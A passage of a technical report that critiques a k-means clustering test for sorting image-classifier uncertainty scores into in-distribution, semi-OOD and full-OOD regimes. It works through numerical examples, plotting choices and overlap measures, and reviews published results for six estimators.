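To fill in a three-way confusion matrix, the experimenter needs two cut-offs on the uncertainty scale. Shen and colleagues get them by clustering the scores. In full, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Score every input by one minus its maximum softmax probability.
2. Remove the extreme scores from each dataset.
3. Pool the remaining scores and set their labels aside.
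4. Split the pool into three clusters.
5. Name the clusters in order of uncertainty, so that the lowest is ID, the middle one semi-OOD and the highest full-OOD.
6. Bring back the labels and count $n_{ij}$, the number of inputs from regime $i$ in cluster $j$.
7. Divide the correct inputs, $n_{11} + n_{22} + n_{33}$, by the total to get the accuracy.

Naming the clusters in order of uncertainty fits the published figures. With cats and dogs as ID, BBP put 58 of 100 semi-OOD images in the highest cluster and 84 of 100 full-OOD images in the middle one. The ordered names give the published accuracy of 51.0%, whereas swapping the names of the upper two clusters would have given 80.7%.

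Two other steps are harder to reproduce. Shen and colleagues did not specify the clustering algorithm or the rule for removing extreme scores in their October 2023 and April 2024 preprints. Their 2026 version in *Pattern Recognition* may be more specific, so it is the first place to check. Both choices matter because the same scores can give very different accuracies depending on them. K-means is the obvious candidate, and the calculations below assume it unless otherwise stated.

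### K-means on a line

Given scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, k-means with three clusters looks for the centres $\mu_1 < \mu_2 < \mu_3$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k}\,(x_i - \mu_k)^2$$

Each score belongs to its nearest centre, and at the minimum each centre is the mean of its cluster. A score $x$ goes to the lower of two neighbouring clusters when $(x-\mu_1)^2 < (x-\mu_2)^2$. Expanding both squares and cancelling $x^2$ leaves

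$$x < \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}$$

so each boundary lies midway between two neighbouring cluster means. The clusters are therefore intervals that don't overlap, as Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017) note in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*. K-means thus amounts to choosing two thresholds, which is one point on the ROC surface. It chooses them to make the clusters compact, and compact clusters need not coincide with the regimes.

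### A perfect order with an accuracy of 4/9

The following example and all calculations from it are this report's own. Nine images have these uncertainties:

- **ID:** 0.001, 0.002, 0.003
- **Semi-OOD:** 0.05, 0.10, 0.15
- **Full-OOD:** 0.40, 0.60, 0.85

The order is perfect, so the volume under the ROC surface is 1, and cut-offs at 0.02 and 0.3 would sort all nine images correctly. The true grouping has a squared error of 0.107, nearly all of it from the full-OOD scores. But the best three-way split has an error of only 0.039. It puts the six ID and semi-OOD images in one cluster, 0.40 and 0.60 in the next, and 0.85 by itself:

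| True regime | Lowest cluster | Middle cluster | Highest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-OOD | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Full-OOD | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The cluster means are 0.051, 0.50 and 0.85, so the boundaries between clusters are at about 0.28 and 0.68. Four of the nine images are on the diagonal of the confusion matrix, so the accuracy is 4/9.

Merging ID with semi-OOD adds 0.014 to the squared error, because the two groups' means are only 0.098 apart, while splitting full-OOD in two reduces it by 0.082. Even the best four-way split merges ID with semi-OOD, and k-means doesn't put a boundary between 0.003 and 0.05 until it uses six clusters.

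The same trade-off applies to large groups. If each regime has $n$ images and the ID and semi-OOD means differ by $\Delta$, merging them adds $n\Delta^2/2$ to the squared error. If the full-OOD scores are spread evenly over a range of width $w$, splitting that range at its midpoint into two clusters reduces the error by $nw^2/16$. The merged split therefore has a lower squared error than the true grouping whenever $\Delta$ is less than about $0.35w$. If full-OOD scores are spread from 0.3 to 0.9, for example, the true grouping can have the lower error only if the other two means are at least 0.21 apart.

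An estimator can thus lose accuracy because its full-OOD scores differ from one another, even when those differences are useful. A digit model might reasonably give handwritten letters an uncertainty of 0.4 and frogs 0.85. Giving both 0.85 would make the full-OOD group more compact and improve the estimator's chances in the clustering test.

### The scale of the score

Clustering the same nine scores on a logarithmic scale gives the opposite result, although their order is unchanged. The base-10 logarithms range from −3 to −2.5 for the ID scores, from −1.3 to −0.8 for the semi-OOD scores, and from −0.4 to −0.07 for the full-OOD scores. The true grouping now has the lowest squared error, 0.29, compared with 0.48 for the next best split. The cluster boundaries correspond to uncertainties of about 0.013 and 0.23, and the accuracy is 9/9.

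Clustering on a logarithmic scale can also fail, because the logarithm magnifies differences among tiny uncertainties, and confident networks produce many of these. With two classes, a lead of 18 in the logits gives an uncertainty of about $10^{-8}$, and a lead of 5 gives about $10^{-2}$. Suppose the three ID scores are $10^{-8}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$. The order is still perfect, but the best split on the logarithmic scale gives each of the two smallest scores its own cluster and puts the other seven images together, so the accuracy is again 4/9. The experimenter would also have to pick a floor, because a score rounded to exactly zero has no logarithm.

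Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same nonzero number, doesn't change the best k-means split. It therefore doesn't matter whether the experimenter clusters uncertainties or confidences, or rescales them linearly for the number of classes. Using the negative logarithm of the maximum probability can change the split, because it stretches the upper end of the uncertainty range. An uncertainty of 0.60 becomes 0.92 and one of 0.85 becomes 1.90, which makes k-means even more likely to split the full-OOD inputs into two clusters.

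An estimator that does badly in the clustering test may therefore still order the regimes well, but space their scores in a way that makes them hard to cluster. Repeating the clustering on a second scale would be an easy way to check.

### Group sizes

K-means weights every image equally, so a large group influences the boundaries more than a small one. If the pool contains ten copies of each ID and semi-OOD score and one copy of each full-OOD score, merging ID with semi-OOD adds ten times as much squared error as before, while splitting full-OOD removes no more than it did. The best split on the ordinary scale then keeps full-OOD in one cluster and misplaces only the copies of the semi-OOD score 0.05, which join the ID cluster.

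Shen and colleagues weight the regimes equally. Each row of a confusion matrix adds up to 9,000 in the experiment with MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and to 100 in the one with cats and dogs. This makes estimators comparable within an experiment, but equal sizes are a poor model of most uses, where in-distribution inputs vastly outnumber out-of-distribution ones.

### What trimming removes

Shen and colleagues "remove predictions with extreme uncertainty from each dataset" so that the worst ID results and the best full-OOD results don't make the clustering unfair. This concern is reasonable because squaring gives distant scores a strong pull on the cluster means, so a few odd images could shift a boundary for thousands of others.

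Trimming each dataset separately requires knowing which dataset each image came from. Suppose 5% of ID images score above the lower boundary. If the experimenter removes the top 5% of ID scores and leaves the boundary where it was, those errors disappear and the ID row of the matrix looks perfect. In use, the system would still receive such images and would attach needless notices to them or reject them.

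Trimming the pooled scores instead of each dataset's scores would need no labels. It would remove the lowest and highest uncertainty scores overall, which for a decent estimator come mostly from ID and full-OOD images respectively. Errors caused by overlap between neighbouring regimes would stay in the matrix.

The effect of trimming depends on how much Shen and colleagues removed. They may have cut 1,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, which would explain the 9,000 ID images, but this is a guess. If it is right, trimming could hide a substantial number of errors. It may also partly explain why all six estimators have a perfect ID row in both published matrices.

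Trimming doesn't reliably fix the problem of spread either. Without the score of 0.85, the best split of the nine-number example still merges ID with semi-OOD and separates 0.40 from 0.60. That split has a squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.025 for the true grouping.

### Boundaries that move with the pool

The boundaries come from the cluster means, so they depend on which images are in the test. In the nine-number example, the house number with an uncertainty of 0.15 is in the lowest cluster, so the test treats it as ID. Removing the three full-OOD images and clustering the remaining six scores again puts the same house number in the highest cluster, so the test treats it as full-OOD, although its score is unchanged.

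A deployed digit classifier can't cluster scores this way, because it has to decide about each image as it arrives, without waiting for a balanced pool of handwritten digits, house numbers and photos of frogs. If a day's images include no frogs, k-means with three clusters will still produce a "full-OOD" cluster, provided there are at least three different scores.

Clustering a test pool once and keeping the boundaries would give usable thresholds, but they would depend on the proportions of the three regimes in that pool and the spread of its scores. Anyone with labelled images from all three regimes could also choose thresholds directly to minimise the number or severity of errors. The accuracy in the matrix is therefore better read as a description of how the scores are spaced than as a forecast of how often a deployed system would be right.

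### Exact and approximate k-means

The name "k-means" covers both the objective and a common method for pursuing it, Lloyd's algorithm. This method starts from three provisional centres, assigns each score to the nearest, moves each centre to the mean of its scores, and repeats until nothing changes. It can stop at a split that no small adjustment improves but that isn't the best one overall. On the nine scores, three different starts lead to three different answers:

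| Starting centres | Lowest cluster | Middle cluster | Highest cluster | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002, 0.10, 0.617 | ID and 0.05 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.105 | 8/9 |
| 0.001, 0.10, 0.85 | ID and semi-OOD | 0.40 | 0.60, 0.85 | 0.051 | 5/9 |
| 0.05, 0.50, 0.85 | ID and semi-OOD | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.039 | 4/9 |

The run in the first row starts from the true group means but doesn't keep the true grouping, because 0.05 is slightly closer to 0.002 than to 0.10. In this example, accuracy falls as the clustering improves by its own criterion, so an experimenter who used a poor starting point could report twice the accuracy of one who found the optimum.

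Wang and Song (2011), in *Ckmeans.1d.dp*, give a medical reason to care about repeatability. A patient whose treatment depends on a cluster should land in the same cluster every time someone runs the analysis. Their software finds the exact optimum for one-dimensional data by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller problems. With the scores sorted, let $D[i,m]$ be the lowest squared error for splitting the first $i$ scores into $m$ clusters. If the last cluster starts at score $j$, the earlier scores must form the best split into $m-1$ clusters, so

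$$D[i,m] = \min_{m \le j \le i}\big(D[j-1,\,m-1] + d(x_j, \dots, x_i)\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared error of one cluster around its own mean. The program fills in $D$ from small problems to large ones and records the best $j$ each time, then traces those records back to recover the boundaries.

This takes time proportional to $kn^2$ for $n$ scores and $k$ clusters. Grønlund and colleagues describe a faster method from 1980, known as quantization and long overlooked, that takes time proportional to $kn$ once the scores are sorted. For three groups of 9,000 images, $kn^2$ is about 2.2 billion and $kn$ is 81,000, so exact k-means is practical for the three-group test. With two or more features per image, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known.

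Restarting Lloyd's algorithm from many random centres would probably find the optimum too, because there are only three clusters. In simulations by Wang and Song, the number of restarts needed grew steeply with the number of clusters. But the exact method is guaranteed to find the optimum, and it would make published results easier to check.

Shen and colleagues report averages over five random initializations. If a cluster boundary moves between two positions from run to run, the average matrix describes a split that never occurred. For example, a semi-OOD row of 4,500, 4,500 and 0 could mean that every run divided the house numbers evenly between the lowest and middle clusters, or that some runs put nearly all of them in the lowest cluster and others put nearly all in the middle one. Publishing the five matrices separately would distinguish the two cases.

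### Other clustering methods

*K-medians* replaces squared distances with absolute distances, which reduces the influence of extreme scores. Grønlund and colleagues show that their exact algorithms also work for k-medians. In the nine-number example, k-medians still merges ID with semi-OOD, because that split has a total distance of 0.494, against 0.552 for the true grouping. The accuracy therefore stays at 4/9.

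A *Gaussian mixture* fits three bell curves to the scores, each with its own centre, width and share of the images. One advantage for the three-group test is that a narrow curve can cover the ID scores and a wide one the full-OOD scores. *Optimal interval clustering* (Nielsen, 2014) extends dynamic programming to mixtures in which every score belongs wholly to one curve and every cluster is an interval. If each cluster must contain at least two scores, the most probable such split of the nine scores is the true grouping, without taking logarithms of the scores.

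The minimum of two is essential because a curve centred on a single score can shrink to zero width, which makes that score infinitely probable and the fit meaningless. Large samples have the same problem when rounding produces many identical scores, as it often does near a confidence of 1, so the experimenter must also set a minimum width.

Gaussian mixtures can also break the order of the regimes if the clusters don't have to be intervals. Suppose the semi-OOD curve is centred on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the full-OOD curve on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. With equal shares, an image at 0.10 counts as semi-OOD. An image at 0.05 is five standard deviations below the semi-OOD centre but only one and a half below the full-OOD centre, so it counts as full-OOD and the digit reader would reject it, even though its uncertainty is lower than the first image's.

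All these methods require the number of clusters as an input. Grønlund and colleagues also analyse a version of k-means that determines this number by adding a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each cluster to the squared error. This version could show whether an estimator's scores fall into three groups or whether the experimenter has imposed the third. However, the answer depends on $\lambda$, and the method can find three clusters that are wrong, as it does for the nine scores with any $\lambda$ between about 0.02 and 0.08.

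### Matching clusters to regimes

Researchers often name clusters after forming them, choosing the assignment of names that gives the highest accuracy. Three clusters have six possible assignments. In the nine-number example, under the best one, the cluster of 0.40 and 0.60 is full-OOD and the cluster of 0.85 is semi-OOD. This raises the accuracy from 4/9 to 5/9 by treating the most uncertain image as more familiar than the two images in the full-OOD cluster.

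The *adjusted Rand index* avoids names altogether by counting pairs of images. Let $R$ be the number of pairs from the same regime, $C$ the number in the same cluster, $S$ the number that share both, and $N$ the number of all pairs. If the clusters were random but kept their sizes, the expected value of $S$ would be $RC/N$. The index measures how far $S$ exceeds that value, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

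$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - RC/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(R + C) - RC/N}$$

The nine images form 36 pairs, with $R = 9$, $C = 16$ and $S = 7$. The expected value is 4, so the index is $(7-4)/(12.5-4)$, or 0.35. The table compares it with the two kinds of accuracy for several outcomes, each with three images per regime:

| Outcome | Accuracy by order | Accuracy by best matching | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
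| Everything in one cluster | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| ID separate, all OOD in one cluster | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Nine-number example, exact k-means | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Three pure clusters, full-OOD in the middle | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the scores separate the regimes completely but rank house numbers as more uncertain than frogs. Best matching and the adjusted Rand index both give this result a perfect mark, and the unordered volume of Feng and colleagues would too. Naming the clusters by order is therefore the better rule for an uncertainty score.

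### Reference points for the accuracy

With groups of equal size, chance accuracy is 1/3. An estimator gets this accuracy if all inputs fall in one cluster, or if its scores have the same distribution in all three regimes. In the second case, k-means still produces three clusters. If they contain shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ of every regime, the accuracy is $(a+b+c)/3$, which equals 1/3 because the shares sum to 1.

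A perfect two-way detector can reach 2/3. Suppose it separates ID from everything else but gives semi-OOD and full-OOD images the same distribution of scores. If k-means keeps ID whole and cuts the OOD scores somewhere, a share $q$ of both OOD groups falls in the middle cluster and the rest in the highest. The accuracy is then

$$\frac{1 + q + (1-q)}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

wherever the cut falls, because every semi-OOD image that a different cut would put right costs a full-OOD image. An accuracy of 67% may look like partial success at telling three regimes apart, but a detector can earn it without any ability to tell a house number from a frog.

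A detector that separates full-OOD inputs perfectly but gives house numbers and handwriting similar scores can also reach an accuracy of 2/3, provided k-means places its extra boundary among the ID and semi-OOD scores. If k-means splits the full-OOD scores instead, the accuracy falls below 2/3, as in the nine-number example. Two estimators that each fail to separate only one pair of groups can therefore get quite different accuracies.

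The reference points change if the groups differ in size. The full test sets contain 10,000 images from MNIST, 26,032 from SVHN and 10,000 from CIFAR-10. Putting all of these images in the lowest cluster would give an accuracy of 22%. Separating ID perfectly would give 78% if all other images went in the middle cluster and 43% if they went in the highest. Averaging the share of correct images in each row of the matrix restores the values of 1/3 and 2/3, but it doesn't remove the larger group's influence on the boundaries.

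## Density histograms and ordered plots

A confusion matrix records only where each score falls relative to two boundaries, so Shen and colleagues also plot the scores themselves, as a histogram and as a sorted list.

### How the plots are made

For the histogram, the experimenter divides the uncertainty range into bins and counts how many images of each dataset fall into each one. If a dataset has $n$ images and $n_b$ of them fall in bin $b$, which has width $w$, the height of the bar is

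$$h_b = \frac{n_b}{n\,w}$$

In a density histogram, the areas of each dataset's bars add up to 1. If 4,500 of 9,000 house numbers fall in a bin of width 0.05, the bar is 0.5/0.05 = 10 high, so a density can be well above 1.

For the ordered plot, the experimenter sorts each dataset's scores from lowest to highest and plots every score against its position in the list. Dividing the position by $n$ makes the curve a plot of the quantiles, so the height at 0.5 is the median and the height at 0.9 is the score that 90% of the images don't exceed. A flat stretch means many images have nearly the same uncertainty, which would be a peak in the histogram, and a steep stretch means few images have scores in that range. A horizontal line at any threshold crosses each curve at the share of that dataset below the threshold, so a reader can work out the confusion matrix for any pair of boundaries from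 the plot.

Two invented groups of ten house numbers illustrate what the matrix leaves out:

| Group | Uncertainty scores |
|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 |
| B | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56, 0.57, 0.58 |

With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.6, both groups have the matrix row 5, 5, 0. But in the density histogram, group A has a single hump around the lower boundary, while group B has two peaks far from it. In the ordered plot, A is almost a straight line, and B has two flat stretches with a jump of 0.48 between them. Moving the lower boundary to 0.35 changes A's row to 7, 3, 0 and leaves B's unchanged. A user would also treat the groups differently, since the model is moderately unsure about every image in A but sure about half the images in B.

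Averages miss the difference too, because both groups have a mean of 0.30. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) reports only averages for a similar set of three groups. The networks were trained on every digit except 4, and the paper compares their mean entropy on the training digits, on fours and on pictures of clothing. The proposed method's means were in the expected order, with the mean for fours only slightly above the mean for familiar digits. That could mean that the networks were slightly uncertain about all the fours, or that they were very uncertain about a few and treated the rest like ordinary digits.

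Box plots, which *GEM-FI* (2026) uses to compare uncertainty on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, give somewhat more detail. A box plot marks the median and the quartiles, which are three points on the ordered curve, and usually the range. For group B, the box would run from 0.04 to 0.56 with the median at 0.30, although no score lies there. Changing the four middle scores to 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 would fill the gap between the two peaks but leave the box plot the same.

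### The hand-drawn ideal

Shen and colleagues compare the estimators' plots with one labelled "Ideal". They drew it by hand to show how uncertainty should behave, increasing gradually but still separating the semi-OOD and full-OOD datasets. Because the plot isn't based on data, nobody can calculate how far an estimator falls short of it.

Very different histograms can also satisfy the rule. Suppose a digit model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 for handwriting, from 0.3 to 0.6 for house numbers and from 0.6 to 0.9 for frogs. These scores fit the rule, and k-means would sort every image correctly if the groups were of equal size. But the average uncertainty on handwriting would be 15%, far too high for a model that misreads 0.5% of it. Conversely, a model that is unsure only about the house numbers it misreads has two peaks in its middle group, like group B. Such a model is more useful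 than the ideal, but its histogram looks worse.

Every ordered curve rises because the experimenter has sorted the scores, and sorted random numbers would rise just as smoothly. A gradual slope within the house numbers therefore doesn't show that the stranger images got higher uncertainty. Testing this would require ordering the images by something measured independently of the model, such as the amount of noise added to a digit or the angle of its rotation.

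The curves may also be missing their ends. Shen and colleagues describe removing extreme scores in the passage on the matrices and histograms, so the plots probably lack those scores too. Trimming the low end of a full-OOD curve would hide its most worrying feature, a few frogs with almost no uncertainty.

### Choices that change the picture

A histogram's shape depends on its bin width. With bins of width 0.1, group A has one hump and group B has two peaks with four empty bins between them. With bins of width 0.3, both groups have the same histogram of two equal bars. Very narrow bins show mostly random variation. For example, 100 images in 100 bins produce a ragged row of bars. *Visualizing distributions* shows the ages of the Titanic's passengers in bins of one, three, five and fifteen years, and recommends always trying several widths. The ordered plot has no bins, so it avoids this choice.

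**Smoothing.** Many papers draw a smooth curve instead of bars. According to seaborn's *Visualizing distributions of data*, the documentation of a plotting library, the usual method smooths the observations with a Gaussian kernel. In effect, it replaces each score $x_i$ with a small bell curve and averages them:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of each bell. A common rule for choosing it, used by Sierra Marquina, Pardo and Franco-Pereira (2025), in *Advanced Biomarker Analysis for Early Alzheimer's Detection*, is

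$$h = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{1/5} n^{-1/5} \min\!\left(s, \frac{\mathrm{IQR}}{1.349}\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and IQR is the distance between the quartiles.

The rule can go badly wrong near the ends of the range, where many uncertainty scores lie. Suppose that in a two-class task such as cats and dogs, where uncertainty runs from 0 to 0.5, 50 images score 0.05 and 50 score 0.45. By this report's calculation, the bandwidth is then about 0.084, and about 28% of the area under the curve lies below 0 or above 0.5, where no score is possible. Reflecting that area back into the range helps, and so does plain binning. The problem doesn't arise for every score. *Why have a Unified Predictive Uncertainty?* (Sarawgi, Zulfikar and colleagues, 2020) smooths the entropy of Gaussian predictions of a continuous quantity, and that entropy has no lower limit.

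**Linear or logarithmic axis.** On a linear axis with bins 0.05 wide, ID scores that are all below 0.05 form a single bar with a density of 20. A group spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 has a density of only 1.1 and is hard to see beside it. It is also impossible to tell from the single bar whether the ID scores are around $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-2}$. A logarithmic axis shows this, but it gives the evenly spread group an apparent peak at the right, because 90% of its scores lie in the last tenfold step, between 0.09 and 0.9. The number of peaks therefore depends partly on the axis.

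**Groups of unequal size.** The full SVHN test set is 2.6 times as large as CIFAR-10's, so with raw counts its bars would be 2.6 times as high even if the two distributions were the same. Dividing by $n$, as in the formula above, removes this effect. In the ordered plot, dividing positions by $n$ gives the curves the same length. Shen and colleagues use groups of equal size, so dividing by $n$ doesn't affect their comparison.

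Normalizing each group separately hides how common each group is. Suppose one input in 100 is a frog, the rest are handwriting, and at some score the frogs' density curve is ten times as high as the handwriting curve. Only about one in eleven images with that score is then a frog.

### Reading published histograms

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains networks on MNIST and tests them on new digits and on letters. It plots the entropy of the predictions, with the digits in the top row and the letters below. It compares a deep ensemble with MC-dropout, which averages several passes through one network with different units randomly switched off.

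Both methods had low entropy on digits, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly with more networks, whereas MC-dropout kept a peak near zero however many passes it averaged. MC-dropout therefore gave near-certain predictions for some letters, which a moderate average entropy across all the letters would have concealed. As a result, when the researchers mixed digits with letters and kept only the confident predictions, accuracy with MC-dropout was low even at high confidence.

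A histogram peak near zero doesn't show which images are in it. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Looking at the images under the peak can help show whether the model is failing generally or only on a few shapes that resemble digits.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows histograms with more than two groups for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs are mirrored images, images with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, images altered slightly to mislead the classifier, butterflies and MNIST digits. Shen and colleagues describe the first three kinds as semi-OOD, since a mirrored dog is still a dog, and the last two as full-OOD.

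The scores for each kind of unfamiliar image shifted clearly away from those for the familiar images. The mirrored and misleading images stayed closer to the familiar images than the butterflies and digits did, which fits the order of the regimes. But the scores for the unfamiliar kinds overlapped heavily with one another, whether they were based on logits, feature distances or stored patterns.

The accuracies in the same paper help to explain the overlap. The maximum softmax probability separated unfamiliar from familiar images with an average AUROC of 0.83, but k-means on that score identified the kind of unfamiliar input only 36% of the time, where guessing among five would give about 20%. A small network trained on the same score with the correct labels reached only 38%, so poorly placed k-means boundaries can't be the main problem. With all the detectors' scores as input, the trained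 network reached 71%, so the scores together contain much of the information that any single histogram lacks.

Uncertainty estimates can be sound even when their histograms overlap heavily. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), uncertainty was low and tightly clustered on familiar inputs, and higher and more spread out on unfamiliar ones. The separation was clear between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but much weaker between two collections of aerial road images. A model that traces roads may well work on both collections, in which case its uncertainty should be similar on both.

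### The overlap coefficient

The *overlap coefficient* replaces the judgement by eye with a number. For two densities $f$ and $g$, it is the area that lies under both curves:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\{f(x), g(x)\}\,dx$$

It is 0 if the groups share no scores and 1 if their distributions are identical. With a histogram, one takes the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adds them up. The example below, made up for this report, has four bins of equal width:

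| Group | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-OOD | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Full-OOD | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Smaller share | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The overlap is 0.3. Merging the bins in pairs gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3 for semi-OOD and 0.6 and 0.4 for full-OOD, which raises the overlap to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Sierra Marquina and colleagues cite guidelines for two groups under which an overlap below 0.35 is excellent differentiation and one above 0.75 is poor. By those guidelines, the same scores show excellent differentiation with the original bins and poor differentiation with the merged ones.

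Merging bins can only raise the overlap or leave it unchanged, and a single bin always gives 1. Using too many bins makes the estimate too low. For example, if the scores for two groups of 100 images come from the same uniform distribution, the true overlap is 1, but with 1,000 bins the expected estimate is about 0.09 because few scores from one group share a bin with scores from the other. A published overlap should therefore be reported with its bin width or bandwidth.

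If the two groups are the same size, a classifier that uses only the score can be at most $1 - \mathrm{OVL}/2$ accurate, or 85% in the four-bin example. Reaching 85% requires labelling the lowest and third bins semi-OOD and the other two full-OOD, which a single threshold can't do. The best single threshold is just above the lowest bin and classifies 75% of inputs correctly. A small overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that a score is useful as a scale of uncertainty.

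### Overlap of three ordered groups

For three groups, Sierra Marquina and colleagues take the area under all three densities at once:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\{f_1(x), f_2(x), f_3(x)\}\,dx$$

They applied it to 118 people aged 75, of whom 45 were healthy, 44 had mild cognitive impairment and 29 had Alzheimer's disease. A logical-memory marker separated the groups better than a frontal marker, with a lower overlap (0.04 against 0.15) and a higher volume under the ROC surface, or VUS (0.72 against 0.66). These figures assume that the frontal marker and the transformed memory marker are normally distributed. With kernel smoothing, the overlaps were 0.09 and 0.19, so the memory marker still ranked first, but its overlap roughly doubled.

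They then ran 1,000 simulations per setting to see how often each measure detected that a marker carried any information at all. Two of the settings, with normal distributions, differ sharply:

| Groups | True overlap | True VUS | Images or patients per group | Detected by overlap | Detected by VUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 0, 0.5 and 1, equal spread | 0.62 | 0.34 | 20 | 72% | 89% |
| Means 0, 0.5 and 1, equal spread | 0.62 | 0.34 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
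| Equal means, standard deviations 1, 1.5 and 2 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 20 | 47% | 6% |
| Equal means, standard deviations 1, 1.5 and 2 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 100 | 99.9% | 4% |

When only the spread differed, the VUS stayed at its chance level of 1/6, even with more data. Sierra Marquina and colleagues conclude that overlap performs better than the VUS in most cases and that relying on the VUS could lead researchers to discard informative markers.

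That is a good argument for a biomarker, where a doctor can learn that both very high and very low values are suspicious. It is weaker for an uncertainty score. If handwriting, house numbers and frogs had the same mean and differed only in spread, half of the frogs would score below the average handwritten digit, so the low VUS would be justified. Overlap also doesn't depend on order, so swapping the scores of the house numbers and the frogs wouldn't change it.

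The three-way overlap has a further weakness for this test, because it can never exceed the smallest overlap between any two of the groups. If every ID image falls in the lowest bin of the four-bin example, the three-way overlap is 0.1. That equals the overlap between ID and full-OOD, usually the easiest pair to separate, while the overlap is 0.6 between ID and semi-OOD and 0.3 between semi-OOD and full-OOD. A model that separates handwriting perfectly from the other two groups but scores house numbers the same as frogs has a three-way overlap of 0. Reporting the three pairwise overlaps would reveal that failure, and the medians on the ordered plot would show whether the groups are in the right order.

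## What the clustering test found for six estimators

Shen and colleagues ran the clustering test twice on BBP, OE, VBOE, WOODS, SDE-Net and ABNN, under fairly equal conditions. Five of the estimators use ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, and SDE-Net uses a network adapted for the comparison. The training outliers were only noisy ID images, so none of the six estimators had been trained on images of house numbers or frogs. The published matrices show averages over five runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied.

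### Handwriting, house numbers and photographs

The first experiment uses 9,000 images each from MNIST (ID), SVHN (semi-OOD) and CIFAR-10 (full-OOD). For all six estimators, every MNIST image fell in the lowest cluster, so the table shows only the other two rows of each matrix. Bold marks the correct cluster.

| Estimator | SVHN, lowest | SVHN, middle | SVHN, highest | CIFAR-10, lowest | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, highest |
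|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBP | 9,000 | **0** | 0 | 3,850 | 2,689 | **2,461** |
| VBOE | 5,929 | **3,071** | 0 | 1,881 | 2,800 | **4,319** |
| SDE-Net | 713 | **320** | 7,967 | 9 | 19 | **8,972** |
| OE | 9,000 | **0** | 0 | 4,104 | 2,506 | **2,390** |
| WOODS | 1,183 | **7,817** | 0 | 338 | 7,797 | **865** |
| ABNN | 5,894 | **3,106** | 0 | 1,253 | 1,457 | **6,290** |

The next table gives the published accuracies, along with the share of each regime in the correct cluster, calculated for this report.

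| Estimator | ID correct | Semi-OOD correct | Full-OOD correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBP | 100% | 0% | 27.3% | 42.4% |
| VBOE | 100% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| SDE-Net | 100% | 3.6% | 99.7% | 67.7% |
| OE | 100% | 0% | 26.6% | 42.2% |
| WOODS | 100% | 86.9% | 9.6% | 65.5% |
| ABNN | 100% | 34.5% | 69.9% | 68.1% |

ABNN has the highest accuracy, but it sorted only 104 more of the 27,000 images correctly than SDE-Net did. The two estimators make opposite errors on house numbers. A digit reader that followed ABNN's clusters would read about two thirds of them without a warning, while one that followed SDE-Net's would reject almost nine in ten. ABNN makes the more worrying error on photographs, putting 1,253 of them in the same cluster as handwriting, compared with 9 for SDE-Net.

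SDE-Net's matrix is close to that of a perfect two-way detector, which would reach two-thirds accuracy. SDE-Net separated handwriting from nearly everything else, which it put in one cluster. Its middle cluster contains only 339 images. ABNN's accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points above two thirds.

WOODS got close to two thirds in a similar way, except that most of the house numbers and photographs share the middle cluster instead of the highest. Its 86.9% on house numbers is by far the best result in that column, but the middle cluster also contains 86.6% of the photographs. If the digit reader treated that cluster as semi-OOD, it would report a digit for 7,817 house numbers and 7,797 photographs.

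ABNN put 3,106 house numbers in the correct cluster and VBOE put 3,071, so nearly all of ABNN's 7.4-point lead comes from the photographs. Compared with ABNN's training, the uniform outlier targets that Shen and colleagues criticise barely reduced VBOE's accuracy on house numbers.

BBP uses Bayesian weights, OE trains on outliers, and VBOE does both, so the three allow a rough comparison of the two techniques. BBP and OE put every house number in the ID cluster and had nearly the same accuracy, while VBOE scored about 18 points higher than either. Kristiadi and colleagues would predict the gain over BBP, since VBOE adds outlier training to a Bayesian network. But OE's result suggests that noisy outliers alone were not enough in this experiment.

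The clustering test omits the remaining combination, an ordinary network with neither ingredient. Shen and colleagues include it in their two-way tests, where its AUROC for MNIST against SVHN is 96.8%, slightly above BBP's 96.0%. Without it, readers can't tell from the matrices how much any of the six estimators improves on plain softmax confidence.

### Good ranking, poor clustering

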